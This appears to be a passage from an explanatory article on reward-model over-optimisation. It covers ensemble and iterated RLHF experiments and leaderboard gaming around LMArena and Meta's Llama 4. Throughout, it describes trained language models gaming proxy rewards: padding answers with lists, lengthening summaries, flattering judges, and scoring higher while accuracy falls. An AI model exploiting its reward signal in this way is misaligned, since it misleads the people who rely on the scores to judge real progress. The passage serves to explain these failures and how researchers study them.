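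Averaging does not correct an error that all the models share. In the helpfulness data, about 8 per cent of both the chosen and the rejected answers were lists. After training on an ensemble, about 50 per cent of the model's answers were lists. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original post. When the researchers rewarded factual accuracy instead, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which removes useful information as well as opportunities for error.

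*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) found the same limit when several language models evaluated answers to school mathematics problems. The combined reward was smoother than a single evaluator's, but late in training it kept rising while the share of correct answers fell. This failure was easy to see because the answers could be checked, but with essays or advice the rising reward might have looked like steady progress.

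### Fresh comparisons

A reward model can learn about new kinds of answer if people compare them. Christiano and colleagues found in 2017 that collecting comparisons only at the start of training gave poor results. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues' formula predicts that splitting the same total distance d into k rounds, each with a new reward model, adds βd × ln k to the gold score. Going from one round to two would therefore add as much as going from two to four.

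Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of training with a simulated judge. In each round, the current policy answered 1,000 prompts, the judge compared pairs of its answers, and the researchers fitted a new proxy and trained the policy again. Over-optimisation shrank as the proxies improved. For most versions of the method, gains became smaller after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

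Keeping the comparisons from every round worked much better than using only the latest ones. Restarting each round from the original policy was reliable but discarded earlier progress, while continuing from the latest policy often carried over its flaws. The experiments used a policy with only 410 million parameters, so the number of useful rounds may differ for larger systems.

Fresh comparisons correct only the errors that the judge can recognise. If people mistakenly prefer flattering answers, asking them about more flattering answers will confirm the mistake. The simulated judge's choices matched the truth, so these experiments show how fresh comparisons work under favourable conditions.

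### When a company maximises the score

A company can over-optimise a score without training on it directly. Chatbot Arena publishes a ranking of language models by their Bradley-Terry scores. A high rank is good publicity, so developers have a reason to submit several versions and publish the one that scores highest.

Choosing the highest-scoring version of a model is best-of-n selection with whole models as the candidates. Suppose a company tests 27 equally good versions, and each measured score has a standard error of 10 Elo points. On average, the top scorer will appear about 20 points better than it is. If the versions really differ, some of its lead will be real, but it may be better only at winning votes.

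In April 2025 Meta announced its Llama 4 models and advertised a score of 1,417 for one of them, Maverick, which put it second on LMArena's leaderboard. The entry was an experimental version tuned for conversation. The version Meta released was different, and later entered the ranking in 32nd place. LMArena changed its rules and said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to please voters.

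*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argued that the problem went beyond one company. It counted 27 versions that Meta had tested privately before releasing Llama 4, and objected that developers could withhold poor results. It also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 models with publicly available weights had together received about 30 per cent. In one of the paper's experiments, adding such data to a model's training more than doubled its win rate on a related test.

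LMArena replied that private testing was open to all developers, that released models were scored on fresh votes, and that some of the paper's figures were wrong. Luck in private testing does not carry over to fresh votes, but any advantage from learning what the site's visitors like does, because the new voters have much the same tastes.

In 2024 the operators began to correct for some of those tastes by adding answer length and formatting, such as headings, lists and bold text, to the Bradley-Terry model. They later made the corrected ranking the default. The correction covers only the features added to the model, so a developer who knows which ones they are can optimise for others, such as flattery or a cheerful tone.

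The incentives have grown since then. In January 2026 investors valued LMArena at $1.7 billion, and it now sells evaluations to AI developers, so the companies it ranks can also be its customers. Publishing the result of every private test would let readers allow for selection. They would still need a test that does not depend on the same votes to find out whether a model has become better or just more popular with voters.
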